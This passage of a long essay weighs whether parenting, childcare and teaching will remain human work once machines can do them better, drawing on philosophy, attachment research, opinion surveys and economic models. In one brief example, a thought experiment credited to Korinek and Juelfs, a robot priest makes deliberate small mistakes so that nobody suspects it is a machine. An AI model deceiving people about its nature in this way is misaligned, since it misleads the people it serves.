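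Bostrom stipulates that the machine supplies the things children gain from imperfect parents, so listing those things does not answer him. It is easier to attack the stipulation itself. Cuthbertson mentions that no AI could improve on a child's drawing for her parents, because they want it for having been made by her. Similarly, if a bedtime story is good for her partly because her own father reads it, no substitute can be perfect, however well it reads.

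In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, the interviewer, Johnathan Bi, bets that most people wouldn't hand over their role as parents even to a machine that was better at nappies, teaching and emotional support. Bostrom seems to agree in part. He replies that relationships are among the likelier places to find a purpose that survives automation, and he sees value in continuing an existing relationship between two particular people. Replacing a parent with a robot would lose that value even if nobody noticed, and anyone who cares about truth in relationships might count the swap as a loss.

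This is a good reason for a father not to leave his six-year-old with a replica of himself. It is a much weaker reason in the case of a newborn, because it depends on a relationship that already exists. If a machine had raised a girl from birth, her relationship would be with the machine, and the same reasoning would count against a human who offered to take over when she was six.

Arena Magazine mentions another of Bostrom's answers, the "gift of purpose" you get when a friend needs you personally to do something. Small children give this gift all day, for example by insisting that Daddy does the buttons, but they can also withdraw it. Quartz's *Will we lose our rights as parents* describes a scene in which a mother who has been away for several nights offers to read to her daughter, who says she wants Anita, the robot nanny, to do it. A child's wishes protect a parent's role only if the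 parent is around enough for the child to want them.

### The goods that parents and children give each other

The political philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend parenthood in their book *Family Values*. In *The Goods of Parenting* (2014), they begin by asking why children should have parents at all. A society could pass each child from baby specialists to toddler specialists, raise children in well-staffed institutions, or leave them to communes of twenty or thirty adults. Brighouse and Swift prefer families because of what they call familial relationship goods, benefits that come only from a parent-child relationship.

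Four features set the parent-child relationship apart. The child is far weaker than the parent and can't leave. The parent has to overrule or manipulate her for her own good, which would be insulting between spouses. He also shapes the values by which she will judge him, and part of his job is to enable her to reject those values. She loves him without choosing to and without holding anything back, while he often has to hide his disappointment or amusement for her sake.

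Children need someone who will do all this, and Brighouse and Swift think many adults, though not all, can't flourish fully without doing it. According to the review of *Family Values* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that adults' interest in raising children is objective and doesn't depend on what adults want or feel. They think this interest is weighty enough that an adequate parent may raise a child even if somebody else would do it slightly better.

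Their example of a father at a political demonstration suggests how they might answer Bostrom. He has no babysitter, so he brings his small daughter along. She would have been better off at the zoo, but he hasn't harmed her and he has a life of his own to lead. A parent who reads the bedtime story less well than the machine could defend reading it himself in the same way.

Another of Brighouse and Swift's thought experiments complicates this answer. They imagine children who need no more looking after than guinea pigs, or than Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, and still grow up well. They think being responsible for such a child would have some value, but that most of the value of parenting comes from meeting the needs of real children. A perfect substitute would create a similar situation. Parents who used it would keep the responsibility but lose most of the experience, while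 those who refused it would be keeping their child in need of them, which would be somewhat worse for her. Brighouse and Swift can defend a slight disadvantage to the child, but they also say the relationship couldn't justify parenthood if it weren't good for children, so a machine that was far better would defeat their argument too.

Brighouse and Swift give little support to anyone who wants to keep human parents in order to pass on a culture. The philosopher Colin MacLeod argued that parents have a special interest in passing on their ideals and seeing themselves carried forward in their children. Brighouse and Swift answer that a parent who makes his child share a value because he is committed to the value rather than to her is using her for his own ends. In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, Swift asks why he may raise his own child in his religion when nobody thinks he may raise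 yours in it. Brighouse and Swift think children should pick up much of their parents' culture by living with them, and that some deliberate sharing is fine if the relationship needs it. By the same reasoning, a group that insisted on human parents in order to preserve itself would be using children for its own ends.

### Gheaus and the better swimmer

Anca Gheaus, a philosopher at the Central European University, thinks adults' interest in being parents shouldn't count at all in deciding who has authority over a child. In *The best available parent* she starts from the liberal principle that power over another person requires that person's consent or, failing that, must serve that person's interests without wronging anyone else. A newborn can't consent, so Gheaus concludes that the moral right to raise the child belongs to whoever would do it best among the people willing to do it.

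She compares parenting to a rescue. If you push someone into the water, you owe him a rescue, but if a stronger swimmer is ready to go in, it would be disrespectful to insist on saving him yourself because it matters so much to you. Gheaus (2015), in *Is There a Right to Parent?*, adds a case about refugees from a remote culture who are trusting, affectionate and unable to cope alone. You grow fond of one of them, and guiding her would enrich your life as nothing else could. Gheaus thinks it would plainly be unjust for the state to give you control of her life for that reason if another arrangement served her better.

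Gheaus is writing about people, but her swimming case doesn't require the rescuer to be human. A drowning man would choose a machine lifeguard if it were faster. At first sight, then, her principle implies that Bostrom's substitute should raise the baby.

Two parts of Gheaus's view soften this. She gives the best parent authority over where the child lives, but lets anyone whose company benefits the child seek a close relationship with her, so a machine in charge couldn't shut out her father as long as he did her good. She also argues that a newborn already has a relationship with the woman who carried her, which makes that woman hard to replace. This fills much of the gap in Bostrom's reasoning about existing relationships, though the argument is weaker for fathers and doesn't apply to a child from an artificial womb.

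She also thinks that very small advantages, such as slightly nicer lullabies, probably shouldn't decide who raises a child, but that sparing the child a harm should count, even one as minor as extra distress over the death of the family cat. Children face many small harms of this kind as they grow up, so Bostrom's "slightly harming" counts under her view. *What Does the Best Available Parent View Require?* (2023), a reply in *Ethics*, which also published her article, argues that her view is underspecified and that its policy consequences are less radical than they look.

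A better reason to withhold authority from the machine comes from Gheaus's own principle. If the machine had authority, whoever built and updated it would have a say in where the child lived and whom she saw. A company that profited from her attachment to its product would then be exercising power over her partly for its own benefit, which Gheaus forbids parents to do. Human guardians who answer to a court would avoid this problem and could still leave much of the daily care to the machine.

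### Whether the carer has to be human

None of these arguments depends on the parent's species. Brighouse and Swift say a child needs a "real, emotionally available, person", and only someone with feelings can be emotionally available. They add that children need parents with interests of their own, because someone who lived only to serve his child couldn't be truly intimate with her. An engineer could give a robot nanny a passion for birdwatching, but if the passion were there to help the child develop, it wouldn't be the robot's own in their sense.

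Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children’s Brain Development*, start from what infants need, including touch, smell, eye contact, facial expressions to copy and appropriate emotional responses. They think a robot can meet needs that only require performing a function, such as singing a lullaby. Today's robots can't offer warm skin or a heartbeat, though later ones might. The harder problem is mutuality, because a robot can display joy without feeling any. Evers and Farisco concede that tired parents also put on a cheerful face, and they leave open whether imitation would be enough for the child. Unlike the robot, though, a mother who smiles at her son's fifth tower of bricks is making an effort for him, and he may one day realise it.

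If these arguments are right, a child needs a carer who loves her and is accountable for her care. When the carer is a machine, human guardians can be accountable for it. Love probably requires consciousness, and nobody has a reliable test for that. If a machine did turn out to love a child, the ethics of the family would give no reason to reject it as a carer, but people would then have to ask whether it was right to build a conscious being to love on demand.

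### What neglected children can tell us about machines

The best-known warning about robot childcare is Sharkey and Sharkey's 2010 paper *The crying shame of robot nannies*. The products then on sale were crude. One, a Hello Kitty robot, could recognise faces, call children by name and chat a little, and its sellers recommended it for people without much time for their child. An online review, which the Sharkeys couldn't authenticate and which may have been a joke, came from a parent delighted that a little boy now called the robot "Kitty Mommy" and hardly talked to the parent.

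The Sharkeys' argument rests on attachment, the bond an infant forms with a main carer. A baby becomes securely attached when the carer reads her signals and responds promptly and suitably, for example by feeding her when she is hungry rather than handing her a rattle. They thought a robot might classify a sad face correctly without knowing whether the child had lost a toy or heard her parents fighting. They predicted that children looked after almost exclusively by robots would form an insecure attachment at best, and possibly develop a disorder. Their point about understanding causes was fair in 2010 but is much weaker now that AI can reason about a family row. However, the talking toys now on sale still misread three-year-olds, and reading a baby who can't talk is a separate skill.

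In Romania, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned children in institutions either to foster families or to stay where they were. Those who stayed scored far lower on intelligence tests than children raised in their original families, and also lower than those who moved to foster homes. The institutions had deprived children of conversation, play and a steady carer all at once. The study is strong evidence that families are better than bad institutions, but it can't show which of the missing things a responsive machine might have supplied.

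Harry Harlow's experiments with baby monkeys in the 1950s come a little closer to testing a machine parent. He gave them dummy mothers, some of bare wire and some covered in soft cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth dummy even when the wire one had the milk, and they explored more bravely when the cloth one was there. But they grew up rocking, clutching themselves and behaving oddly with other monkeys. Later researchers found that monkeys did better when the dummy hung from the ceiling and swung, and better still when they grew up with dogs.

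The Sharkeys conclude that a robot would probably be better than nothing but a poor replacement for a parent. The dogs suggest that a carer needn't belong to the infant's own species, which supports the case for the machine, but a dog is also warm and alive and has wants of its own. The Sharkeys acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about robots, and that a few hours with one may do no more harm than television, especially if the child is securely attached to someone else.

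Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with Sharkey and Sharkey on many points but thought they had exaggerated the threat. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, placed themselves in the middle ground among their commentators. The experiment that would settle the question, having machines raise children from birth with almost no human contact, would be unethical. People will instead learn from families who use a little more of the technology each year, so Evers and Farisco's advice to judge it by type, context and extent is sensible, though most of the worry is about very extensive use.

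The Sharkeys also feared that "better than nothing" would become an excuse to buy robots where children needed more staff. That is a serious risk in 2026, but the excuse would be weaker in an economy without material need.

### Parents, relatives and paid carers

Brighouse and Swift's argument mainly defends the role of parents. Grandparents, family friends and nannies can have close and valuable relationships with a child, but the special good of parenting lies in being responsible for making sure everything gets done and deciding how. A parent can keep that good while leaving a machine to sterilise bottles. It is uncertain how much more a parent can hand over, because feeding, washing and dressing help to form the bond between parent and child, as the Sharkeys point out.

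Gheaus would protect more people. In her essay *The Best Available Parent* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she suggests legal ways for willing adults to become additional parents, secular godparents or honorary aunts and uncles, if the child would benefit. Parents might have to put up with adults they would rather avoid, which she thinks may be fair to ask in return for the privilege of raising a child. In her earlier article of the same title, she also argues that once a child has bonded with such an adult, parents owe it to both of them to let the relationship continue.

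Some nannies do most of the parenting, and Brighouse and Swift call it a tragedy that the official parents can end the relationship whenever they like. On Gheaus's view, such a nanny could claim a right to go on seeing the child, but neither argument gives her a right to a wage. Nursery workers who change every few months have a weaker claim. The quality of care also matters more than who pays for it. In one study the Sharkeys cite, children in home-based day care with an attentive carer had about the same levels of a stress hormone as children at home with their mothers, while levels were higher in group settings with less focused attention. This supports giving a child a few steady adults, but it doesn't settle whether any of them should be paid.

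### Who does the work if it stays human

At present those adults are mostly women. In 2018 the United Nations' International Labour Organization combined time-use surveys from 64 countries and found that women spent an average of 4 hours 25 minutes a day on unpaid care, including housework, while men spent 1 hour 23 minutes. In 2024 it estimated that care responsibilities kept 708 million women out of the labour force, compared with 40 million men. In the American Time Use Survey, women living with a child under six have in recent years spent a little over an hour a day on physical care such as feeding and bathing, and men about half an hour. Women also do most paid care, and make up about 96% of pre-primary teachers in OECD countries. If nothing else changed, a rule that kept childcare human would leave most of it to women.

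Feminists have disagreed for half a century about whether machines are the remedy. In *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), Shulamith Firestone traced women's subordination to pregnancy and child-rearing. She wanted artificial wombs, the automation of drudgery, and households of about ten adults who would raise children together for a fixed number of years. Even Firestone wanted people to bring up the children, but she objected to leaving it to one woman. Brighouse and Swift accept three or four parents but worry that "parenting by committee" would dilute intimacy and authority, so they would probably find Firestone's households too big.

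Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek come closest to her today, but *After Work* (2023) is cautious about gadgets because household technology has a poor record of saving time. American housewives without jobs spent over fifty hours a week on housework in the 1920s and again in the 1960s, after washing machines and vacuum cleaners had spread, partly because standards of cleanliness had risen. Hester and Srnicek therefore want to combine labour-saving technology with communal care and generous public facilities. Robot nannies could easily raise the standards of childcare in the same way. If a machine can stimulate a toddler at every waking moment, parents may start to feel that they have to as well.

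Silvia Federici, who helped found the Wages for Housework campaign in the 1970s, doubts that machines can take over much of this work. She argues that the physical and emotional sides of care are inseparable, so that washing a frightened child also means calming her. Like the similar claims about teaching, this could prove false as robots improve. Her older point has lasted better. In 1975 she wrote, "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work." By praising the goods of parenting, philosophers can make it easier to treat the four and a half hours as their own reward, even though much of that time goes on laundry and cooking, which have very little to do with the relationship between parent and child.

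Brighouse and Swift call the traditional division of labour unjust to women and add that it has deprived men of something very valuable. The point about men follows from their own argument, because if caring for a child is as good for adults as they say, fathers who leave most of it to mothers are missing out.

The effect of a childcare robot would depend a good deal on whose work it replaced. Evers and Farisco compare Sweden, where 86% of children aged one to five were in nurseries in 2022, with Italy, where nurseries had places for 28% of the youngest children, below the European target of 45%. A robot might give an Italian mother time for a job or a degree. In Sweden, the government might use robots to close good nurseries and save money, leaving children at home with a robot and their mostly female teachers out of work.

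If nobody needed a wage, a woman who stayed at home would no longer risk poverty or depend on her husband's income, but her day would be just as long. A mother and father could leave the laundry and the bottles to the machine and take turns getting up for the 3 a.m. feed. That arrangement would keep most of what Brighouse and Swift value.

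## Whether people will want human teachers and pay for them

A mother and father who take turns getting up for the 3 a.m. feed don't need anyone to pay them. A teacher who wants a wage needs a customer, even in a country where she could live comfortably without one. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that go to people only because customers want a person to do them. Such workers provide human-intrinsic goods, which are goods or services whose point is partly that a human provides them, like a live concert. Korinek and Juelfs think these jobs depend on three assumptions:

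1. Buyers can tell a person from a machine.
2. Buyers still prefer the person when the machine's results are as good or better.
3. People have enough income, from wages or from capital, to pay for human services.

Even if all three are true, wages could be too low to live on if there were few nostalgic jobs and many people wanted them.

### Knowing who is teaching

Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than any human priest does and makes small mistakes on purpose so that nobody suspects it is a robot. Parents could be fooled in the same way by Mrs Adler, the imaginary machine teacher whose pupils took her for a woman in her forties. Nobody can build a body like hers yet, so parents can still see for themselves that a teacher at school is human. This is much harder online, where a family that pays for a human tutor who only sends text messages already has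 to rely on the company's word.

In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, describes someone who paid $2 million for a Picasso that turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. It was a perfect visual replica, but the owner was still unhappy because they wanted a painting that Picasso had made, and they couldn't confirm that by looking at the canvas. Buyers of human teaching may need something like the art world's experts and paperwork to confirm that a human did the teaching. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become an occupation.

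It will be harder to certify how much of a human teacher's work is her own. Downes, Cranefield and Wu asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI (*Morally Repugnant AI?*, 2026). One academic used it to get the key points for a lecture but wouldn't let it write the whole lecture, because then the lecture wouldn't be her contribution. Parents can't see which tasks their child's teacher gives to AI. If software reads the child's essays and writes the comments she signs, parents who asked for a human teacher probably aren't getting what they wanted.

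### What people say about machines that do the job better

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School ran the broadest survey on the second assumption, with 2,357 American adults and a list of 940 occupations. Each person rated ten occupations chosen at random, saying whether AI should take over the job's core tasks, first given what AI can do now and then imagining that it could outperform people at a much lower cost. The share of occupations that most raters supported automating rose from 30% in the first case to 58% in the second, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

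Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance with seven questions, such as whether the respondent would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing the job. Downes and colleagues explain that an occupation counted as repugnant to automate only if its average score was reliably above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. About 12% of occupations met that standard. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers' Jobs* reports scores of 5.91 for clergy and 5.86 for childcare workers.

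Even with better and cheaper AI, 42% of occupations had no majority for automation, but only 12% were off limits on moral grounds. The roughly 30% in between lacked majority support but did not meet the standard for repugnance. The results for single occupations are rough, because on average only about 25 people rated each one. A job that people mildly objected to automating could easily have missed the standard. Childcare scored so high on repugnance that the small number of raters makes little difference to its result.

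Schoolteachers are a less clear case than childcare workers. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 100 uses of AI from 1, completely unacceptable, to 7, completely acceptable, for *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025). About 70 people rated each use. The ratings that bear on teaching and childcare are these:

| Use of AI | Acceptability (4 is neutral) |
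|---|---|
| Designing school curricula | 4.26 |
| A robot giving classroom lectures instead of a human teacher | 3.72 |
| Replacing a human worker because AI does the job more efficiently | 3.68 |
| Grading students' work without human review | 3.23 |
| A robot caring for children, including feeding and nappies | 1.89 |

People rated the robot lecturer almost the same as replacing any worker with a more efficient machine. They objected more to a machine that marks students' work than to one that lectures. Robot childcare got the same score as a romantic relationship with a robot. A teacher of five-year-olds spends much of the day on work closer to childcare than to lecturing, so people would probably rate a robot in that job between the robot lecturer and robot childcare.

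Eriksson and colleagues also asked why. Participants ticked the qualities they thought each use had. For the robot lecturer, 37% ticked "risky", 53% "creates benefit" and 58% "unnatural". For the robot carer the figures were 86%, 15% and 78%. Across the 40 personal uses of AI in the study, acceptability fell by about 1.04 points as the share who saw risk went from none to everyone, and rose by about 2.72 as the share who saw benefit did the same. Suppose experience convinced people that robot carers were safe and useful, so that only 20% saw risk and 80% saw benefit. The rating would then rise by

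1.04 × (0.86 − 0.20) + 2.72 × (0.80 − 0.15) ≈ 2.5

which takes 1.89 to about 4.3, just above neutral, even if as many people as before found it unnatural. This is a projection from differences between uses, and nobody has watched opinion on any one use change in this way. But it gives a reason to doubt that the refusal in Friis and Riley's survey is permanent. It is easy to tell people to imagine a robot nanny that outperforms a human one, and much harder for them to believe in it while they answer.

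Both surveys were American. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a comparison in which people in the United States, India and Saudi Arabia were the most afraid of AI in jobs such as judge and doctor, while people in Turkey, Japan and China were the least afraid. American surveys may therefore overstate resistance elsewhere. People with different stakes in a school may also disagree. *Is AI Our Ally in Early Childhood Education?* (Camparo, Pernaudet and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 208 parents, teachers and members of the public, and according to its full title, the answer depends on who you ask.

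### Whether stated views predict choices

People can say in a survey that childcare should stay off limits to machines without paying nursery fees, and a parent who works nights might answer differently if a safe robot were on sale.

In an experiment that comes nearer to a choice, Elisabeth Paulson and Kirk Bansak asked 9,000 people to choose between a human and an algorithm to approve a loan or decide whether to release a defendant before trial. When the two performed equally well, people favoured the human by 4.3 percentage points for the loan and 7.6 for the defendant. Beliefs about which did better made a bigger difference. Search Engine Journal reports that for the defendant, 56% of people who already thought algorithms did better at these tasks chose the algorithm, while 63% of those who thought humans did better chose the human. People may partly believe whatever suits their preference,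 so this doesn't prove that evidence would change their minds. Still, the human's advantage of four to eight points is small, and a good enough machine could overcome it.

Some objections seem firmer. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a majority of Americans who opposed AI said they wouldn't change their view even if it proved safe and beneficial. This doesn't contradict Friis and Riley's results, because they asked a cross-section of adults about particular jobs, while these respondents already opposed AI in general. A committed minority could still keep human schools open for its own children.

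Even firm moral objections can fade. Acting was repugnant to many people for over 2,000 years, and in Rome actors couldn't vote or hold office. Marginal Revolution's *Repugnant Economics* (2026) argues that people changed their minds when they came to see acting as a skill rather than as renting out one's body. Parents might accept a robot nanny more readily if they thought of it as equipment, like an incubator, rather than as a replacement for themselves.

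The best evidence would be what people buy when a machine is available, and Ozimek has collected several examples. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Imas describes how Starbucks tried fewer staff and more automation, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

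The waiters are weaker evidence than they look, because a tablet can't carry plates. The musicians are a better test, since a recording can completely replace a performance. But a reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that since 1900 the American population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person. Live music survived as an occasional pleasure, while recordings took over most of people's listening time. If teaching went the same way, most children would still have human teachers, but for much less of the week.

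Parents at Alpha School have actually chosen a kind of teaching, but they pay for both its adult guides and its software, so we can't tell from their spending which they value. Evidence from workers is even harder to interpret. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the winter of 2024–25. Workers' wishes may not predict their behaviour, but it's just as possible that these workers had never tried a chatbot or that their employers didn't allow it.

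Surveys may predict how people vote better than what they buy. Public schools teach about nine in ten American pupils, and a voter who would feel betrayed by a robot teacher can vote against robot teachers without giving anything up herself. A ban would apply her preference to every classroom, including those of children whose parents would have paid for one.

### Why richer people might buy more human time

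Imas makes the most hopeful argument that people will pay, and he starts with farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and now fewer than 2% are. Machines made food cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Economists call a good a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which Imas cites, attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to this effect of rising income and most of the rest to falling prices.

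Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap, as tractors did with food, and people to spend more of their money in what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what is bought. He includes teachers and childcare workers in this sector. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for education, entertainment and eating out.

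Imas explains why this demand wouldn't run out with mimetic desire, an idea he takes from the French thinker René Girard. People want things partly because others want them, and want them more if others can't have them. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In a later experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to one made with AI, perhaps because bidders assumed that a machine could always make more.

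This evidence is weaker for schools than it seems. If people value a human teacher partly because other children don't have one, that part of the value would disappear in a country that gave every child a human teacher. Exclusivity could keep tutors employed in rich households, but ordinary schools will keep human teachers only if people still want them when every child has one.

The spending figures also don't show that rich parents valued having a human teach their children. In 2022, parents who wanted their children educated had to pay people to do it, because nothing else worked well enough. Their school fees show that they valued education, and perhaps small classes and a better chance at university. The same problem applies to Imas's count of nearly 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality and similar work. Many of them have jobs because no machine could do the work, and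 the count doesn't show how many would keep them if one could.

Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy, not that the labour share will rise or even hold steady. He thinks the argument works best for rich countries, since poorer ones have often grown by making standard goods for export.

### A model in which people end up paying mostly for each other

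Philip Trammell, an economist writing for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that human-intrinsic goods will keep the labour share high. But in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) he first shows how little preference for human work it could take. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods she has and L the quantity of human services. No amount of machine-made goods can give her more than 10 units of satisfaction, and no amount of human services more than 1. The first machine-made good is also worth ten times as much to her as the first human service. She would do perfectly well with no human services at all.

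The important difference between the two is that machines can multiply and people can't, since there is at most one worker for each person. Suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives the spending on each, so labour's share of spending is

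e^−1 / (e^−1 + 10K × e^−K)

Spending on labour, the top of the fraction, is always about 0.37. When K is 2, spending on machine-made goods is 2.71, so labour gets 0.37 out of 3.07, or about 12%. When K is 5, spending on machine-made goods falls to 0.34 and labour gets 52%. When K is 10, labour gets 99%, because people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

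This is about the best case anyone has made for well-paid human teaching, because it requires only a mild taste for human company and doesn't require everyone to share equally in the benefits. With K at 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget would buy no human services, while a very rich person would spend about five-sixths of her money on them. Human teaching paid for in this way would go mainly to the better off unless public money changed that.

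Trammell gives several reasons why the world probably won't work like this. Natural resources, beaches and historical objects stay scarce, as human services do. In some contests, such as wars, more spending may always be useful because each side needs to have more than the other. Some people who care about status may also start competing over who owns the most companies instead of who has the largest staff, and over time they will own more of the world than those who still compete over staff. The reasons that matter most for teaching, however, are about time and new inventions.

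### Six hours in a school day

In the first model, a person can have any amount of human services without giving up anything but money. But a concert takes an evening, and during that evening she can't do anything else. Trammell therefore offers a second version,

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

where L is now the share of her time that she spends on human services and N is the quality of what machines offer. A little more time with people gains her 1 unit of satisfaction for each unit of time, and loses her N(1 − e^−K). Once the loss is greater than 1, she should spend no time on human services, even if they are free. Trammell compares this with taxis. Rich people who prefer a self-driving Waymo wouldn't take an Uber with a human driver even if it cost nothing.

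Suppose the person is a nine-year-old with a six-hour school day. Let an hour with a human teacher be worth 1, counting everything the child gains from it, including company and a sense of belonging. Let N be 1.2, so that an hour with the best possible machine is worth 20% more. K has the same values as in the first model.

| K | Labour's share of spending in the first model | Worth of a machine hour | Hours a day with a human teacher |
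|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.76 | 6 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 52% | 1.19 | 0 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.20 | 0 |

In the first model, abundance led to nearly all spending going to people, but in the second, the child spends none of the school day with a person once K passes about 1.8. If N were 0.9 instead, the child would spend all six hours with a person however abundant machines became. The result therefore depends on whether the best machine lesson is better than a human one, all things considered.

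The sudden switch from six hours to none comes from assuming that every hour with a teacher is worth the same. The first hour probably matters most. Suppose successive hours with the teacher are worth 3, 1.6, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 (again, I have invented the figures). If a machine hour is worth 1.2, the child should spend two hours with the teacher and four with the machine, and should give up the teacher entirely only if a machine hour becomes worth more than 3. The mixed school did so well in the earlier town example for the same reason.

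Machines can also save time, which weakens Trammell's argument. If software could teach the core subjects in two hours a day, as Alpha promises, a child would have four more hours to spend with people. A child can also have a teacher and a machine at the same time, as the pupils in Nigeria did. But many other things will compete for the hours that software frees. Trammell mentions a suggestion that birth rates have fallen because raising a child is about as enjoyable as ever, while the alternatives have improved. Children may likewise come to prefer other things to an afternoon with a patient adult, even if they enjoy that afternoon as much as before.

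### The argument over new kinds of goods

N might not stay at 1.2. Trammell thinks it keeps rising, because inventors keep finding uses for machines that earlier generations couldn't have imagined. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will one day spend all their income on songs, because they will have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want, while a song will take as much singing as ever. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on songs, because inventors created cars and phones, which no number of horses could replace.

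His other example is Coca-Cola Original, which had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now. Nobody managed to copy it perfectly, but rivals kept bringing out different drinks that people liked about as well. In the same way, a machine could replace much of what people now get from a human teacher without resembling one. A history lesson in which pupils question the inhabitants of a simulated Pompeii would not copy anything a teacher does.

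In the comments under Imas's essay, Trammell wrote that rich people seem to have spent more than poor people on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer, he argued, and still spend almost nothing on human performers. He doesn't think today's billionaires show how ordinary people will spend once they are that rich, because by then there will be new machine-made things to buy. Imas replied that performers are the wrong example because the relational sector also includes education, care and hospitality. He argued that machines may take over the routine tasks in these jobs, leaving the human part as the main thing customers pay for. He added that rich people today still pay for people even though they have plenty of automated substitutes, which medieval lords did not.

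Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a good deal over time. The question is therefore how much of what people now spend on teaching is for the human being and how much is for the result. Trammell lists teaching, with nursing and haircuts, among the services where it has been hard to use less labour, and says the main reason is that human minds and hands could do things no machine could. If he is right, the large sums that countries now spend on teachers are weak evidence about a future in which machines can teach. Imas's reply works for restaurants, whose customers can already buy cheap machine-made frozen meals at the supermarket, but less well for schools, because good machine tutors are only a few years old and nobody has had a full machine alternative to turn down.

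### Adults pay and children attend

Neither economist's model fits schooling exactly, because in both the person who pays for a service also spends the time on it. With a human teacher, the parent pays and the child spends the time. If people will stop buying human services because they have better things to do with their time, parents may go on buying human teaching for their children long after they have stopped going to concerts themselves.

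Buying for a child can also make parents less willing to pay for a human. The usual evidence on demand for human service comes from adults treating themselves. A woman who would happily wait longer to be served by a human waiter may feel she has no right to accept lower reading scores for her daughter in exchange for a human teacher.

Parents' choices also depend on what other parents choose. Suppose two families each value a human class at 3 and a machine class at 2. If only one child has the machine, her family gains another 2 from her getting ahead, and the other family loses 2. If the neighbours keep the human teacher, a family gets 2 + 2 = 4 by switching and 3 by staying. If the neighbours switch, it gets 2 by switching and 3 − 2 = 1 by staying. Both families therefore switch and end up with 2, when they could have had 3. Both would truthfully say in a survey that they prefer human teachers,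 but neither would buy a human class.

The outcome changes if getting ahead is worth less than 1, because switching while the neighbours stay with the teacher would then be worth less than 3, and neither family would have a reason to go first. In an economy without material need, a better exam result wouldn't protect a child from poverty, so this sort of race might slow down, though parents who care about status would still have reasons to compete. A state that decided for every school at once could stop the race however much getting ahead was worth, which is one reason to expect voters as well as consumers to settle the matter.

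Students and children have preferences too. The physics students at Harvard said they felt more engaged with the AI tutor than in class, and the girl who asked for the robot nanny Anita did so without considering her mother's need for purpose. Even if parents and governments pay for human teachers, a teenager who finds the lessons slow can make them worthless by not listening.

### How many teachers a country could employ

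Even if parents and voters firmly wanted human teachers, keeping a country employed would take a great many teachers. The United States has a labour force of about 170 million and roughly 54 million school pupils, or about three workers for every pupil.

| Pupils per teacher | Teachers needed | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.6 million | 2% |
| 10 | 5.4 million | 3% |
| 5 | 10.8 million | 6% |
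| 1 | 54 million | 32% |

American schools now have about 15 pupils per teacher, though classes are larger because teachers don't teach every hour of the day. If the country kept all its teachers, 2% of its workforce would be in teaching. Reaching five pupils per teacher would take about 7 million more teachers, a very large number to recruit and train, but more than nine in ten workers would still be doing something else.

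Younger children need more adults per child. The United States has about 18 million children under five, and paid care for all of them, with three children to each adult, would take another 6 million workers. Together with the 10.8 million teachers needed for schools with five pupils per teacher, that makes nearly 17 million people, or about a tenth of the labour force. If each job were split into two half-time jobs, they would employ about a fifth. Smaller families would reduce the need for workers, and a quarter fewer pupils would cut the number of teachers to 8.1 million.

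These numbers assume that somebody pays for every child. If only the richest 1% of families could afford human teachers, and each hired one for every child, the country would have work for about 540,000 teachers, or 0.3% of the labour force. Unlike their demand for paintings, rich families' demand for teachers is limited by how many children they have. This is where Korinek and Juelfs's assumption about income matters most for teaching, since total demand depends on how many families have money and hardly at all on how much the richest have.

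Pay would depend on how many people wanted the jobs. If 170 million people needed wages to live and there were only 17 million of these jobs and little other work, pay could fall below subsistence even if every parent wanted a human teacher. In an economy without material need, far fewer people might apply, but a school board could still fill its posts with people who like teaching enough to do it for very little.

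## What counts as work when nobody needs the product

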